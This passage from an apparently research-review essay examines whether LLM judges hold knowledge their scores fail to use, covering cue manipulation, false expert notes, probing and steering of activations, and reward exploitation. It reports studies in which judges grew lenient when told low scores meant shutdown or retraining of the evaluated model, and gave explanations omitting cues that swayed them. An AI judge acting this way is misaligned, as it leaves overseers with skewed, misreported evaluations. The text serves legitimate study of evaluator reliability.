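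In a further analysis, however, Mancoridis and colleagues required a model to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly, and this only modestly improved its chance of getting the next ten questions all right. A model that is right 95% of the time would get ten in a row in only 60% of attempts, so the standard is demanding. Even so, a tester who has seen a judge identify padding in three answers shouldn't conclude that it can do so in general.

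A deeper version of the objection comes from a test by Mancoridis and colleagues, who had models produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate query, asked the same model which it was. The average inconsistency was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini scored 0.03. In one of the paper's illustrations, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write a line that fits it, and then seems to recognise that the line doesn't rhyme.

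They take such results as a sign that the model has conflicting notions of the same idea. On that view, a judge that calls an answer padded but still gives it a 9 has no settled concept of padding, rather than knowledge that it fails to use. The direct question happens to bring out the more accurate of its conflicting notions.

More testing can help decide between these readings. If the judge's concept of padding is unstable, its answers should vary with the wording of the question, and it should often make mistakes when it has to cut the padding itself. If the judge has the concept but doesn't apply it in scoring, it should identify the same sentences under every wording, delete them when it edits, and make mistakes mainly when scoring. A high d′ across several wordings and tasks would be hard to reconcile with an unstable concept.

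The evidence for the deeper objection is also limited. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the wide differences among them suggest that inconsistency isn't a fixed property of language models. The researchers didn't run a comparable test on people. They give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still commit it. A single contradiction may also be a slip, so it doesn't by itself show what the model lacks.

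### Other explanations for a correct reply

A judge that correctly calls an answer padded may do so for a reason that has little to do with recognising padding.

The wording of the question may suggest the answer to the judge. Including honest answers in the test exposes a judge that says yes to everything, and the tester can also ask a more open question, such as which sentences, if any, the reader could do without, then compare the reply with the sentences that were actually added. If three of an answer's ten sentences are padding, a judge picking three at random has a 1 in 120 chance of choosing the right ones. The tester should also leave out any hint about where the answer came from or what will happen to it, since such cues can change the verdict.

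The judge may also be repeating an approved opinion. Chat models have learned that people disapprove of padding and flattery, so a judge can condemn both without examining the answer. To rule this out, the tester needs cases in which the approved opinion is wrong. A eulogy is supposed to be full of praise, a bedtime story may repeat itself on purpose, and a short reply about a medicine may leave out a warning that the patient needs. A judge that calls the eulogy flattery and praises the short reply for its brevity is repeating the opinion without considering what the reader wants. Another test is to have the judge delete whatever it calls padding and let people compare the two versions without knowing which is which. If they miss nothing in the shorter version, the deleted text was padding.

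The remaining possibility is that the direct question sets a different task from the scoring prompt, so the two replies don't conflict. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, contains an example. When a user claimed to have invented a new colour, the model called it "absolutely a breakthrough". An AI rating gave this reply the maximum score for sycophancy, but the AI verdict recorded the user's claim as "Challenged", which was a pass. The verdict concerned whether the model had agreed with a harmful premise, and the claim about the colour was harmless. The two ratings would be consistent even if the same model had given both, because a reply can be flattering without being harmful.

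A judge may rate answers differently when it scores them separately than when it compares them, even if the criterion is the same. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech by adding silence to the clips. One judge, UniSRM, gave padded and unpadded clips almost the same score separately, but strongly preferred the unpadded ones when it compared them. A single score may just be too coarse to show a small difference, so this result doesn't establish that the judge had knowledge it failed to use when scoring. Comparison doesn't always produce the better judgement, either. Every judge that compared clips preferred those that were 6 decibels louder, a bias that often didn't show in the separate scores.

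In their regrading, Wang and colleagues changed two things in Qwen3-32B's prompt. They added a warning about empty claims, and they required the model to quote its evidence, whereas the original prompt had told it to give no explanations. Testing four versions of the prompt would separate the effects of these changes: the original, one with only the warning, one with only the quotations, and one with both. If quotations alone lowered the scores, the critic already had the right standard but had to be prompted to check. If only the warning lowered them, the critic could find the missing content but hadn't been treating its absence as a reason to withhold credit. The tester would still have to find out whether the warning had reminded the critic of a standard or supplied one.

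A judge that fails the direct question may still have the relevant information. According to *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), probes trained on judges' internal activations can often recover the right preference when the judges' verdicts are wrong. Failing the direct question is therefore weaker evidence about what a judge knows than passing it under good controls.

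## How the evaluation setting changes a judge's verdict

A judge that recognises padding in one conversation but rewards it in another may be responding to the conversation as well as the answer. One hypothesis is that it can tell which answer is better but scores according to cues about what is expected in that evaluation. Similarly, a pupil who finds a novel dull may praise it in an essay for a teacher who loves it.

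To test whether the setting affects a judge's verdicts, researchers leave the answer unchanged and add a cue, such as a sentence about what the scores are for, a label naming the author, or a note from an earlier reviewer. If the verdicts change more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference. This method doesn't change the judge's task, as asking it directly about padding would.

### Consequences for the model under evaluation

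In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges how their scores would affect the model that wrote the answers. The researchers collected 1,520 answers of four kinds: good, borderline, plainly harmful, and refusals. One borderline answer accurately described how household chemicals react but left out the safety advice.

Three judges labelled each answer safe or unsafe under four prompts, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. The neutral prompt didn't mention consequences. Each of the others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

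| Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −6.0 / 0.0 | −5.3 / +2.0 | −4.0 / +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | −7.1 / −1.5 | −2.3 / −6.5 | −9.8 / +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6.0 / −2.7 | −5.3 / −3.3 | −7.3 / −4.0 |

*Change in the share of borderline answers that each judge called unsafe, in percentage points, compared with the neutral prompt. The first figure is for the HarmBench dataset and the second for WildGuard. From the tests by Gupta and colleagues.*

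The peak drop of 9.8 points reported in the abstract, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came from the promise of wide release. The largest drop from a warning of retraining or shutdown on these two datasets was 7.1 points, though the abstract describes the bias as a response to such warnings.

The effect is also less consistent than the abstract suggests. Across all four kinds of answer, the share called unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench and rose in three. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two datasets, but its detailed results average 0.3 to 2.6. Because all three altered prompts are compared with the same neutral run, an unusually strict neutral run would make all of them look lenient.

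The consequences may not have caused the drop. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant, while the warnings also mentioned a safety monitoring programme or a safety audit. Mentioning a safety evaluation could change how a judge interprets "unsafe". A fifth prompt that mentioned an audit without consequences would have separated the effect of the consequences from the effect of mentioning an evaluation.

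Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of release to make the judges stricter. They suggest that judges avoid conflict whenever a prompt mentions high stakes. Another possibility is that the judges favoured the model under evaluation, since high scores would protect it from retraining or shutdown and lead to a wider release. Neither explanation fits the verdicts on refusals of ordinary, harmless questions. When the prompt warned of shutdown, Qwen called these refusals unsafe 5.7 points more often and DeepSeek-V3 11.3 points more often.

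The abstract calls the bias implicit because the judge's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences. Only DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning. The researchers searched 4,560 of its reasoning texts for terms such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users", and reported no matches. A keyword search can miss paraphrases. The lack of matches is also odd because the list included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. Planting a few mentions in the texts would have shown whether the search worked.

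### Labels for authors and dates

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two texts and briefly explain the choice. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt included an invented label for each text, for instance that a human expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts in place, and measured two things:

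verdict shift rate = (verdicts that change when the labels swap) / (all pairs)

cue acknowledgment rate = (explanations that mention the label) / (all explanations)

The reported shift rates are net figures. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, and in 42% with the labels swapped. The reported shift is the difference, 30 points, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. More may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

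Gemini's preference for the newer explanation was weaker, at 16 points. GPT-4o favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points, and an ordinary human author over an unknown source by 7. Gemini favoured a human author over a language model by 22 points with stories. None of the explanations mentioned a label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges did mention education.

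| Judge | Net shift towards the "educated" author, stories | Explanations that mention education, stories | Explanations that mention education, factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 6.5% | 58% |
| Llama3-70B | 46 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% | 76% |

*Effect of labelling one author educated and the other uneducated, in the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues. Shifts are in percentage points.*

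Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories depended heavily on the label, but its explanations almost never mentioned it. Qwen, by contrast, mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, although swapping that label produced a net shift of only 3 points. So whether a judge's explanation mentions a label is a poor guide to whether the label influenced the judge.

The prompt may largely explain why the judges didn't mention the label. They had to choose first and give a reason second, so the written reason came too late to affect the choice. They also had to explain why the chosen text was better, which is different from explaining what influenced them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) attributes made-up rationales to such score-first formats. A fairer test of whether judges can report the label's influence would be to have them reason before choosing,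 and then ask them whether the label made a difference.

### The same disagreement in two roles

A model may also decide differently when it acts as a judge than when it talks to a user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. In one setting, the first model gave its answer and a user objected, in some versions with the second model's full reasoning. In the other, the first model acted as a judge and saw both answers side by side. The first model's original answer was correct in about half the cases, and the second model's was correct in the rest.

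| Setting | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge compares the two answers | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User presents the rival's full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User presents only the rival's letter, for assessment | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| User says "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% |

*How often models switched to the rival answer, averaged over eight models tested by Kim and Khashabi.*

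Overall, the models switched answers in 56.1% of cases when a user presented the full reasoning in conversation and in 43.6% when they acted as judges. (GPT-4o-mini switched less often in conversation, at 37.6%, than as a judge, at 46.1%.) In conversation, the models gave up more wrong answers and more correct ones. If we count a wrong answer given up as a hit and a correct one given up as a false alarm, the averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.64 for the judges and 0.54 for the conversation. The role mainly changed how readily the models switched, and had less effect on how well they distinguished good answers from bad ones.

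In the last two settings, the user supplied the same information, an answer letter with no argument for it. The models adopted the letter 24% of the time when the user asked them to weigh it against their earlier analysis, and 85% of the time when the user simply asserted it. Even in the second case, they kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.77. These values are rough because they average over very different models. Still, the models seem to have kept some information about which of their answers were right, even though they gave up their answers far more often.

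### Fuller instructions

Even the length of a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten reasoning models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded 600 answers to very hard exam questions and was given the verified answer to each question. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and no design scored below 92.7%.

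Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. It was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. This difference involves few answers, because a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only 21 errors on 600 answers. At 81.3% leniency, it accepts about 17 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, and at 52.4% it accepts 11 wrong answers and rejects 10 right ones.

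The longest prompt also changed the standard for passing. For example, the judge had to fail a response for a single critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A judge that passes a response under the short prompt and fails it under the long one may be following its instructions correctly both times.

All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the answers. On the 47 most disputed answers, designs disagreed 17.5% of the time when they differed only in their prompt and 36.5% when they differed only in their model. Accuracy on clear cases is high partly by definition, because the researchers counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the designs agreed on it. More reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

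*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* points out that a critic's leniency is a bias that training can exploit. A critic that wrongly accepts 17 answers gives the policy more bad examples to copy than one that wrongly accepts 11, even if both are equally accurate overall.

### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied agent judges, which can run code, query databases and open files before deciding whether another AI system has completed a task. Each judge first assessed an attempt at a task three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then did the same with a note added to its prompt. If the judge had passed the attempt, the note said that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the note said that the expert had found them all met. The note was therefore false whenever the judge's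 first verdict was right.

The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, but failed the work anyway because of the expert's opinion.

Some verdicts would have changed even without the note. If a judge is right about a task in 80% of runs, the majority of three runs will still be wrong about 10% of the time. Brown and colleagues found the same reversal rate with a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, so that note may have had little effect. The confident note overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, but only 5% when the prompt also warned that earlier reviews might be unreliable and told the judge not to defer to them. Chance therefore probably accounts for no more than about 5 of the 18 percentage points.

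To find out what made the note effective, the researchers gave Sonnet failed work and a fixed list of faults to look for, then counted how many more faults it reported when they added different notes. A note asserting that a fault was present had much more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. Attributing the claim to a domain expert had the most effect and attributing it to an earlier AI judge the least, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

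On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, so the notes didn't simply make judges lenient.

Brown and colleagues also had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run and choose among three explanations: the judge had invented evidence, stopped investigating too early, or reached the right conclusion again and then deferred to the note. The models chose deference in 67% and 75% of cases for the two Claude judges. The smaller judges' failures were spread across all three explanations.

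This is the best evidence in these experiments that a judge had the right verdict and gave it up, because the judge stated the correct conclusion in the same run. But one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, was also a judge under study, and none of the three could answer "none of these". A program could also check the outcomes of these tasks, which is rarely possible when the question is whether a paragraph wastes the reader's time.

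### Other explanations for a changed verdict

In most of the experiments, a changed verdict shows only that the setting influenced the judge. A judge that is guessing will also sometimes switch from a right verdict to a wrong one, and the neutral prompt may not be the one that brings out what a judge knows. At least three explanations compete with the idea that the judge knew better.

The judge may be predicting what human raters would say, including any favour they show to experts. If so, people who see the same labels should change their choices in the same way, which none of these experiments tested. The effect should also disappear if the judge is asked for the verdict of raters who never saw the labels.

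The judge may instead be treating the label or note as evidence. Experts are usually right about their field, and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias as relying too heavily on authoritative sources, but a changed verdict doesn't show that the reliance was excessive. If the judge is treating these cues as evidence, credible sources should have more influence than doubtful ones, and labels should have none once the judge learns that the tester assigned them at random. A bare statement of consequences should also have no effect, since it provides no information about the answer.

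The ranking of sources in the experiment by Brown and colleagues fits this well. So does the fact that the note changed 30% of Sonnet's wrong verdicts, compared with 18% of its correct ones. The labels on stories fit less well. An author's education says little about a story that the judge can read in full, yet labels of all kinds shifted verdicts by an average of 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The two Claude judges also gave in more often when they had investigated for longer, although their own findings should have made them less dependent on the expert. (Harder tasks may take longer and leave more room for doubt, which would produce the same pattern.)

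The third possibility is that the judge has no stable standard, so a small influence may decide the verdict when an answer is borderline or two stories are equally good. If so, the verdict should also change when the tester repeats or rewords the neutral prompt, and it should rarely change in clear cases. The large shifts on borderline answers are consistent with this, but any influence has the most effect when a decision is close. The small net effect of gender and ethnicity labels suggests that not every label changes verdicts, although changes in both directions could have cancelled out.

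A judge without a settled view may also default to a habitual verdict. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) modelled judges as assessing some answers accurately and guessing on the rest. They estimated that when guessing, GPT-4 chose "correct" 69% of the time, Llama-2-70B 99% and JudgeLM-7B only 19%. A change of setting might alter such a habit without changing the judge's knowledge about the answer.

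| Explanation | Neutral prompt, repeated and reworded | Judge learns that the labels are random | Prompt expresses a wish but gives no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge knows better but follows the evaluation's apparent wishes | Same correct verdict | Effect remains if the label still hints at a wish | Verdict follows the wish |
| It predicts human raters | Same verdict, right or wrong | Effect remains if the raters would have believed the labels | Verdict changes only if it would sway the raters |
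| It treats the setting as evidence | Mostly the same verdict | Effect disappears | No change |
| It has no stable standard | Verdict varies | Effect may remain | Verdict may change either way |

*What each explanation predicts in three tests.*

The last test comes closest to isolating the original hypothesis. Suppose a judge prefers the concise answer in all 20 neutral runs, across several wordings of the prompt. The tester then adds that the developers hope the padded answer will win and haven't read either answer. If the judge now chooses the padded answer, it has abandoned a stable and correct verdict for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answers. The tester would still need to show human raters the same sentence, because a judge that was only predicting their verdicts would also switch if the sentence swayed the raters.

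## What a judge's internal activations reveal

When a judge gives a wrong score, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to its output, to find out whether it had the information to give a better score. A mid-sized judge may compute 5,120 activations per token at each of 40 layers, then reduce them all to a verdict of one letter or digit, so information that would support a better verdict could be lost along the way.

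### Detecting a flaw and describing it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave an early version of this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarise part of a text, detect flaws in summaries, and describe those flaws. The same network learned all these tasks, so anything it could detect in one should have been available in the others.

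To compare the abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the summaries that each ability could select:

- Generation: the average quality of a single summary.
- Discrimination: the model writes two summaries, and the researchers keep the one that it considers less likely to be flawed.
- Critique: the model criticises both summaries, people rate how serious each valid criticism is, and the researchers keep the summary with the milder one.

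If discrimination selects better summaries than critique does, the model can apparently detect flaws that it doesn't describe. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. The gap for summaries was about as large in big models as in small ones. For addition and a reading test, however, critique did better than discrimination. Critique has an advantage in this comparison because a model can raise a doubtful objection and let a person check it.

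A gap doesn't prove that the model has found a specific flaw that it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might rate a summary as flawed because the writing style matches a labeller whose summaries tend to have flaws. Their method also compares one kind of output with another, so it can't show what information the network contained before it replied.

### What the printed score leaves out

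Some information is lost because a judge prints its scores as whole numbers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate answers one at a time. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the answer that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and a higher or equal score in 92.6%, so it gave tied scores in 42.5%.

To recover finer differences, they weighted each possible rating n by the probability that the judge would print it:

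weighted rating = Σ n × p(n)

Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with 90% probability and a 9 with 10% probability, and gives another answer the same scores with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but averaging the scores by probability gives weighted ratings of 8.1 and 8.4. On tests with pairs of answers, weighted ratings generally matched or beat printed scores, by up to five percentage points on average. Training a separate classifier on the activations helped mainly when a judge's output probabilities were unreliable. So the output probabilities are enough to recover some apparently hidden knowledge.

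### How probes and steering work

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one that predicts which of two answers is better, a researcher:

1. shows the judge many pairs of answers for which people have already marked the better one;
2. records the activations at one layer just before the judge gives its verdict;
3. finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the people's choices;
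4. tests the formula on pairs that played no part in finding the weights.

The formula is

probability that answer A is better = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ again turns the sum into a probability. With two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = 0, the sum is 1.1 and the probability about 75%. The judge itself stays unchanged. The final step is essential because thousands of weights can fit almost any set of labels by accident.

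A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that this information affects the verdict. To test that, researchers change the activations during a run. In steering, they add a direction v, which is a list of numbers as long as h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researchers check whether the verdict changes more than it does with a random direction of the same length. They can also remove a direction, so that later layers receive no information along it.

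### A benchmark where judges do worse than chance

*Opening LLM Judges* examines whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one, or has it internally but doesn't show it in the verdict. The researchers studied 64 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, on 14 datasets. The main test ran 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair looks better.

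The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time when averaged over both orders of the answers, which is worse than guessing. On the easy part of LLMBar, the median judge reached 89%. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6% on the adversarial part.

That figure alone is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, because a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs, and a probe trained on the labels could have learned that rule. The researchers removed whatever they could predict from nine surface features, such as length, position and formatting, and trained the probes again. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On pairs balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. So a little over half of the probes' advantage over guessing remains after the measured features are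 removed.

Unmeasured features may explain some of the rest. The wrong answers in this dataset were included because they look good, so anything that impresses a judge is a sign of the worse answer. A probe could learn to choose the answer that sounds less impressive, without any information about which answer does what the user asked.

In a smaller comparison on four benchmarks, prompting judges to ignore length and position raised their average accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, while probes of their activations reached 68.2%.

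### Where probing helps

To predict where a probe will be useful, the researchers trained a classifier using only the lengths of the two answers. They call its accuracy the surface-confound score.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
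| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

*Agreement with human labels in per cent, averaged over 50 judges in "Opening LLM Judges". The verdicts are averages over both orders of the answers.*

Across the eight benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the improvement from a simpler kind of probe. The researchers suggest using probes when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels. They think the final stage of a judge's computation goes wrong in such cases and hides a better assessment. But these are also the benchmarks where a probe gains most by learning how length relates to the labels, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

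On JudgeBench, response length is almost useless as a cue to the right answer, and both the judges' verdicts and the probes do little better than guessing. The probes may have missed something, but these results don't suggest that the judges knew the right answers and failed to give them.

Two further tests were closer to a critic's usual work, because the judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Probing brought no clear benefit. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that length can't bias a comparison when there is no second answer, but length can still raise a single score. The result is also weak evidence for any explanation, because each test used only 80 human scores and the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with them.

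### What happened when researchers removed a bias

The researchers also changed activations in 41 of the judges. They ran a judge with the two answers swapped and copied activations from that run into the original one. The copied activations typically began to reverse the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, so the decision starts to form well before the output. The researchers could not read the verdict directly from the activations until about 91% of the way through.

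They then looked for the sources of particular biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, reduced the preference for an answer's position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a single set of directions changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

Removing the length bias didn't increase agreement with human labels. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that the judge knows better, in which it has already reached the right verdict and the length bias overrides it, because removing the bias should then have corrected many verdicts. Perhaps another bias took over, or perhaps the information that the probe reads never becomes a preference for either answer.

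### Directions that lower a score

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal effects of misleading cues. They collected answers to 4,500 questions and added cues to them. A note that most earlier reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score Llama-3.1-8B gave it by an average of 1.56 points out of ten. Most favourable cues had little effect. Slight padding raised the score by about 0.16 points, while a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered it by about 0.46. The main exception was a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, which raised the score by about 0.78.

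The researchers found a direction for each harmful cue by comparing activations with and without the cue in cases where the score had dropped sharply. Adding the direction to the activations for an unaltered answer lowered the score, as if the cue were present. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score close to its original level. Random directions of equal length had at most about a tenth of the effect. Another cue's direction had less than half the effect of the correct one but several times the effect of a random one, so the cues seem to affect the score partly through the same mechanism.

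This is good evidence that the directions can control scores. Xu and colleagues don't claim that the cues normally work only through these directions. Their steering experiments also used three cues that lower scores, whereas a policy learns exploits that raise them. A restored score is only the score the judge gave before, which may have been wrong.

The activations revealed whether a cue was present much more reliably than whether it would lower the score. Xu and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers detected harmful cues with an AUC of about 0.97, even when the score hadn't changed, so a judge's activations can evidently encode a cue that doesn't change its score. Classifiers predicted whether the score would drop with an AUC of 0.82 on three new benchmarks,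 compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text.

### Praise and agreement are separate

Praising a bad business plan and agreeing that helium is the lightest element both count as sycophancy, but they may have different internal causes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* investigates this by locating directions in a model's activations for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. Each direction is the average activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that don't.

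In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat. So the early layers represented agreement in general, and only later layers separated the two kinds. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2.

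Steering confirmed that the directions affect behaviour separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the other two behaviours changed by an average of about one point at most. The effects were less separate for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed the praise rate by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Selective steering still worked in Qwen3-30B after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

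If the same holds for judges, sycophancy is more than one fault. A judge could learn to mark down agreement with false claims and still reward praise, so a single sycophancy score could miss a serious weakness. Correcting for sycophancy by lowering the score of every answer that agrees with the user would also penalise answers to users who are right.

However, the models in these experiments were answering users, whereas a judge reads praise that another model wrote. The researchers had also inserted the praise into the example replies, so the praise direction may partly represent the wording of compliments, although they varied the wording to prevent this. A test on judges would remove the praise direction during scoring. If the faults are separate in judges too, flattering answers should lose their advantage, while the scores of answers that agree with false claims should stay the same.

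### Whether the probe learned to judge by itself

A probe trained on human labels may learn a task that the judge can't do. Any language model has to represent the topic and wording of a text, and a probe can combine this information in ways that the judge never does. In that case, the probe's good judgement comes from the labels.

The results across 50 judges give some reason to suspect this. Even after surface features were removed, probes beat the shuffled-label control for every judge, including one with only 360 million parameters. A model that small is unlikely to have much hidden judgement. But probes were more accurate on better judges, so they probably also use something that better judges have.

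Shuffled labels show that a probe can't score well on arbitrary answers, but they don't rule out that it learned a real pattern specific to that dataset. Testing the probe on another dataset is more informative, because a grasp of quality should carry over better than a quirk of one benchmark. The probes in "Opening LLM Judges" did poorly on benchmarks they weren't trained on, beating the judges' verdicts in only one case out of eight, though a version trained on pooled datasets gained about three points.

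Another control is to use no labels. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model two copies of each comparison, one ending with a statement that Choice 1 was better and the other with a statement that Choice 2 was. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of what the copies share, such as the topic. They also subtracted the average effect of the words "1" and "2", then found the direction along which the remaining differences varied most. They expected this direction to reflect whether the stated choice matched the model's own assessment.

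These label-free probes agreed with human judgements better than ordinary prompting did in all but one case, a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Learning from labels can't explain the improvement, although someone still has to determine which end of the direction means "better". Part of the improvement may come from the different prompt, which gives the model a verdict instead of asking it to produce one.

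### Whether the judge uses what the probe reads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that a signal can be easy to read in a part of the network where steering doesn't help. They trained probes to detect when a model gives up a correct answer after a user questions it. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on one type of component, the multilayer perceptron, was 97.3% accurate. But steering that component along the probe's direction lowered the accuracy of the model's second answers from 42.6% to 39.6%, while steering it along a random direction raised accuracy to 45.1%. Steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%.

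"Opening LLM Judges" supports the claims that a probe can read the right preference from a judge's activations and that changing certain activations changes the verdict. It leaves open the separate question of whether the judge uses the preference that the probe reads.

If a judge knows better but scores by something else, we would expect the information to have little effect on its scores. But if the information affects nothing the judge does, there is little reason to call it the judge's knowledge. A tester could remove the direction for padding both when the judge scores an answer and when it answers a direct question about padding. If the judge then failed the direct question but gave the same scores as before, and removing random directions changed neither its answer nor its scores, that would be strong evidence that it uses the information to answer questions but not to score. This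 result would also give the knowledge-score gap an internal explanation.

### Whose preferences the probe reads

Even a probe that passes these tests only predicts the labels it learned from. On MT-Bench, the probes agreed with the human labels in 75.6% of cases, while human raters agreed with one another in only 64.6%. The probes may have learned what good answers have in common or the raters' shared habits, including a preference for longer answers.

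Genadi and colleagues found that the activation direction they identified for giving in to users overlapped little with directions that other researchers had linked to truthfulness. A probe that detects whether a claim is true may therefore not show whether the model will defer to a user who is wrong, let alone whether it can tell candid advice from flattery.

To fix this, researchers could choose the labels more carefully, training one probe on people's quick ratings and another on ratings from people with time and relevant information. They could then compare the probes on cases like the business plan. If the first probe picks the flattering reply and the second picks the candid one, the activations contain enough information to predict both preferences, but neither probe alone would show which preference the judge holds.

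### Open and closed models

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-4.1, so the evidence about hidden knowledge comes from open models. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 only on its behaviour. Harmful cues lowered its scores by 0.36 points on average, compared with 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. Similar behaviour makes similar internal causes more plausible, but different mechanisms can produce the same scores.

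Results from older open judges may also be a poor guide to newer ones. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested more often turned against padded answers, so removing a direction that makes a judge favour length would not help them. Developers of closed models can run these experiments on their own judges. Outsiders can only check whether a closed judge makes the same mistakes as an open one under the same prompts before they assume that the same explanation applies to both.

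## Whether a judge's knowledge protects the reward during training

A judge's ability to recognise padding is useful in practice only if it affects the score and continues to do so while a policy trains against it. One way to test this is to give the critic better instructions, more room to reason or clearer criteria. If it was rewarding an exploit because it failed to use what it knows, it should stop, and the exploit should stay unrewarded as training continues. If the critic lacks the knowledge, these changes should do little.

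Preventing exploits throughout training is harder than removing one. When Qwen3-32B regraded the empty answers it had rewarded, this time with a new prompt, their scores fell sharply. But the policy that wrote those answers had been trained against the old prompt. A policy trained against the new one might have found a different exploit.

### A critic that has the right score available

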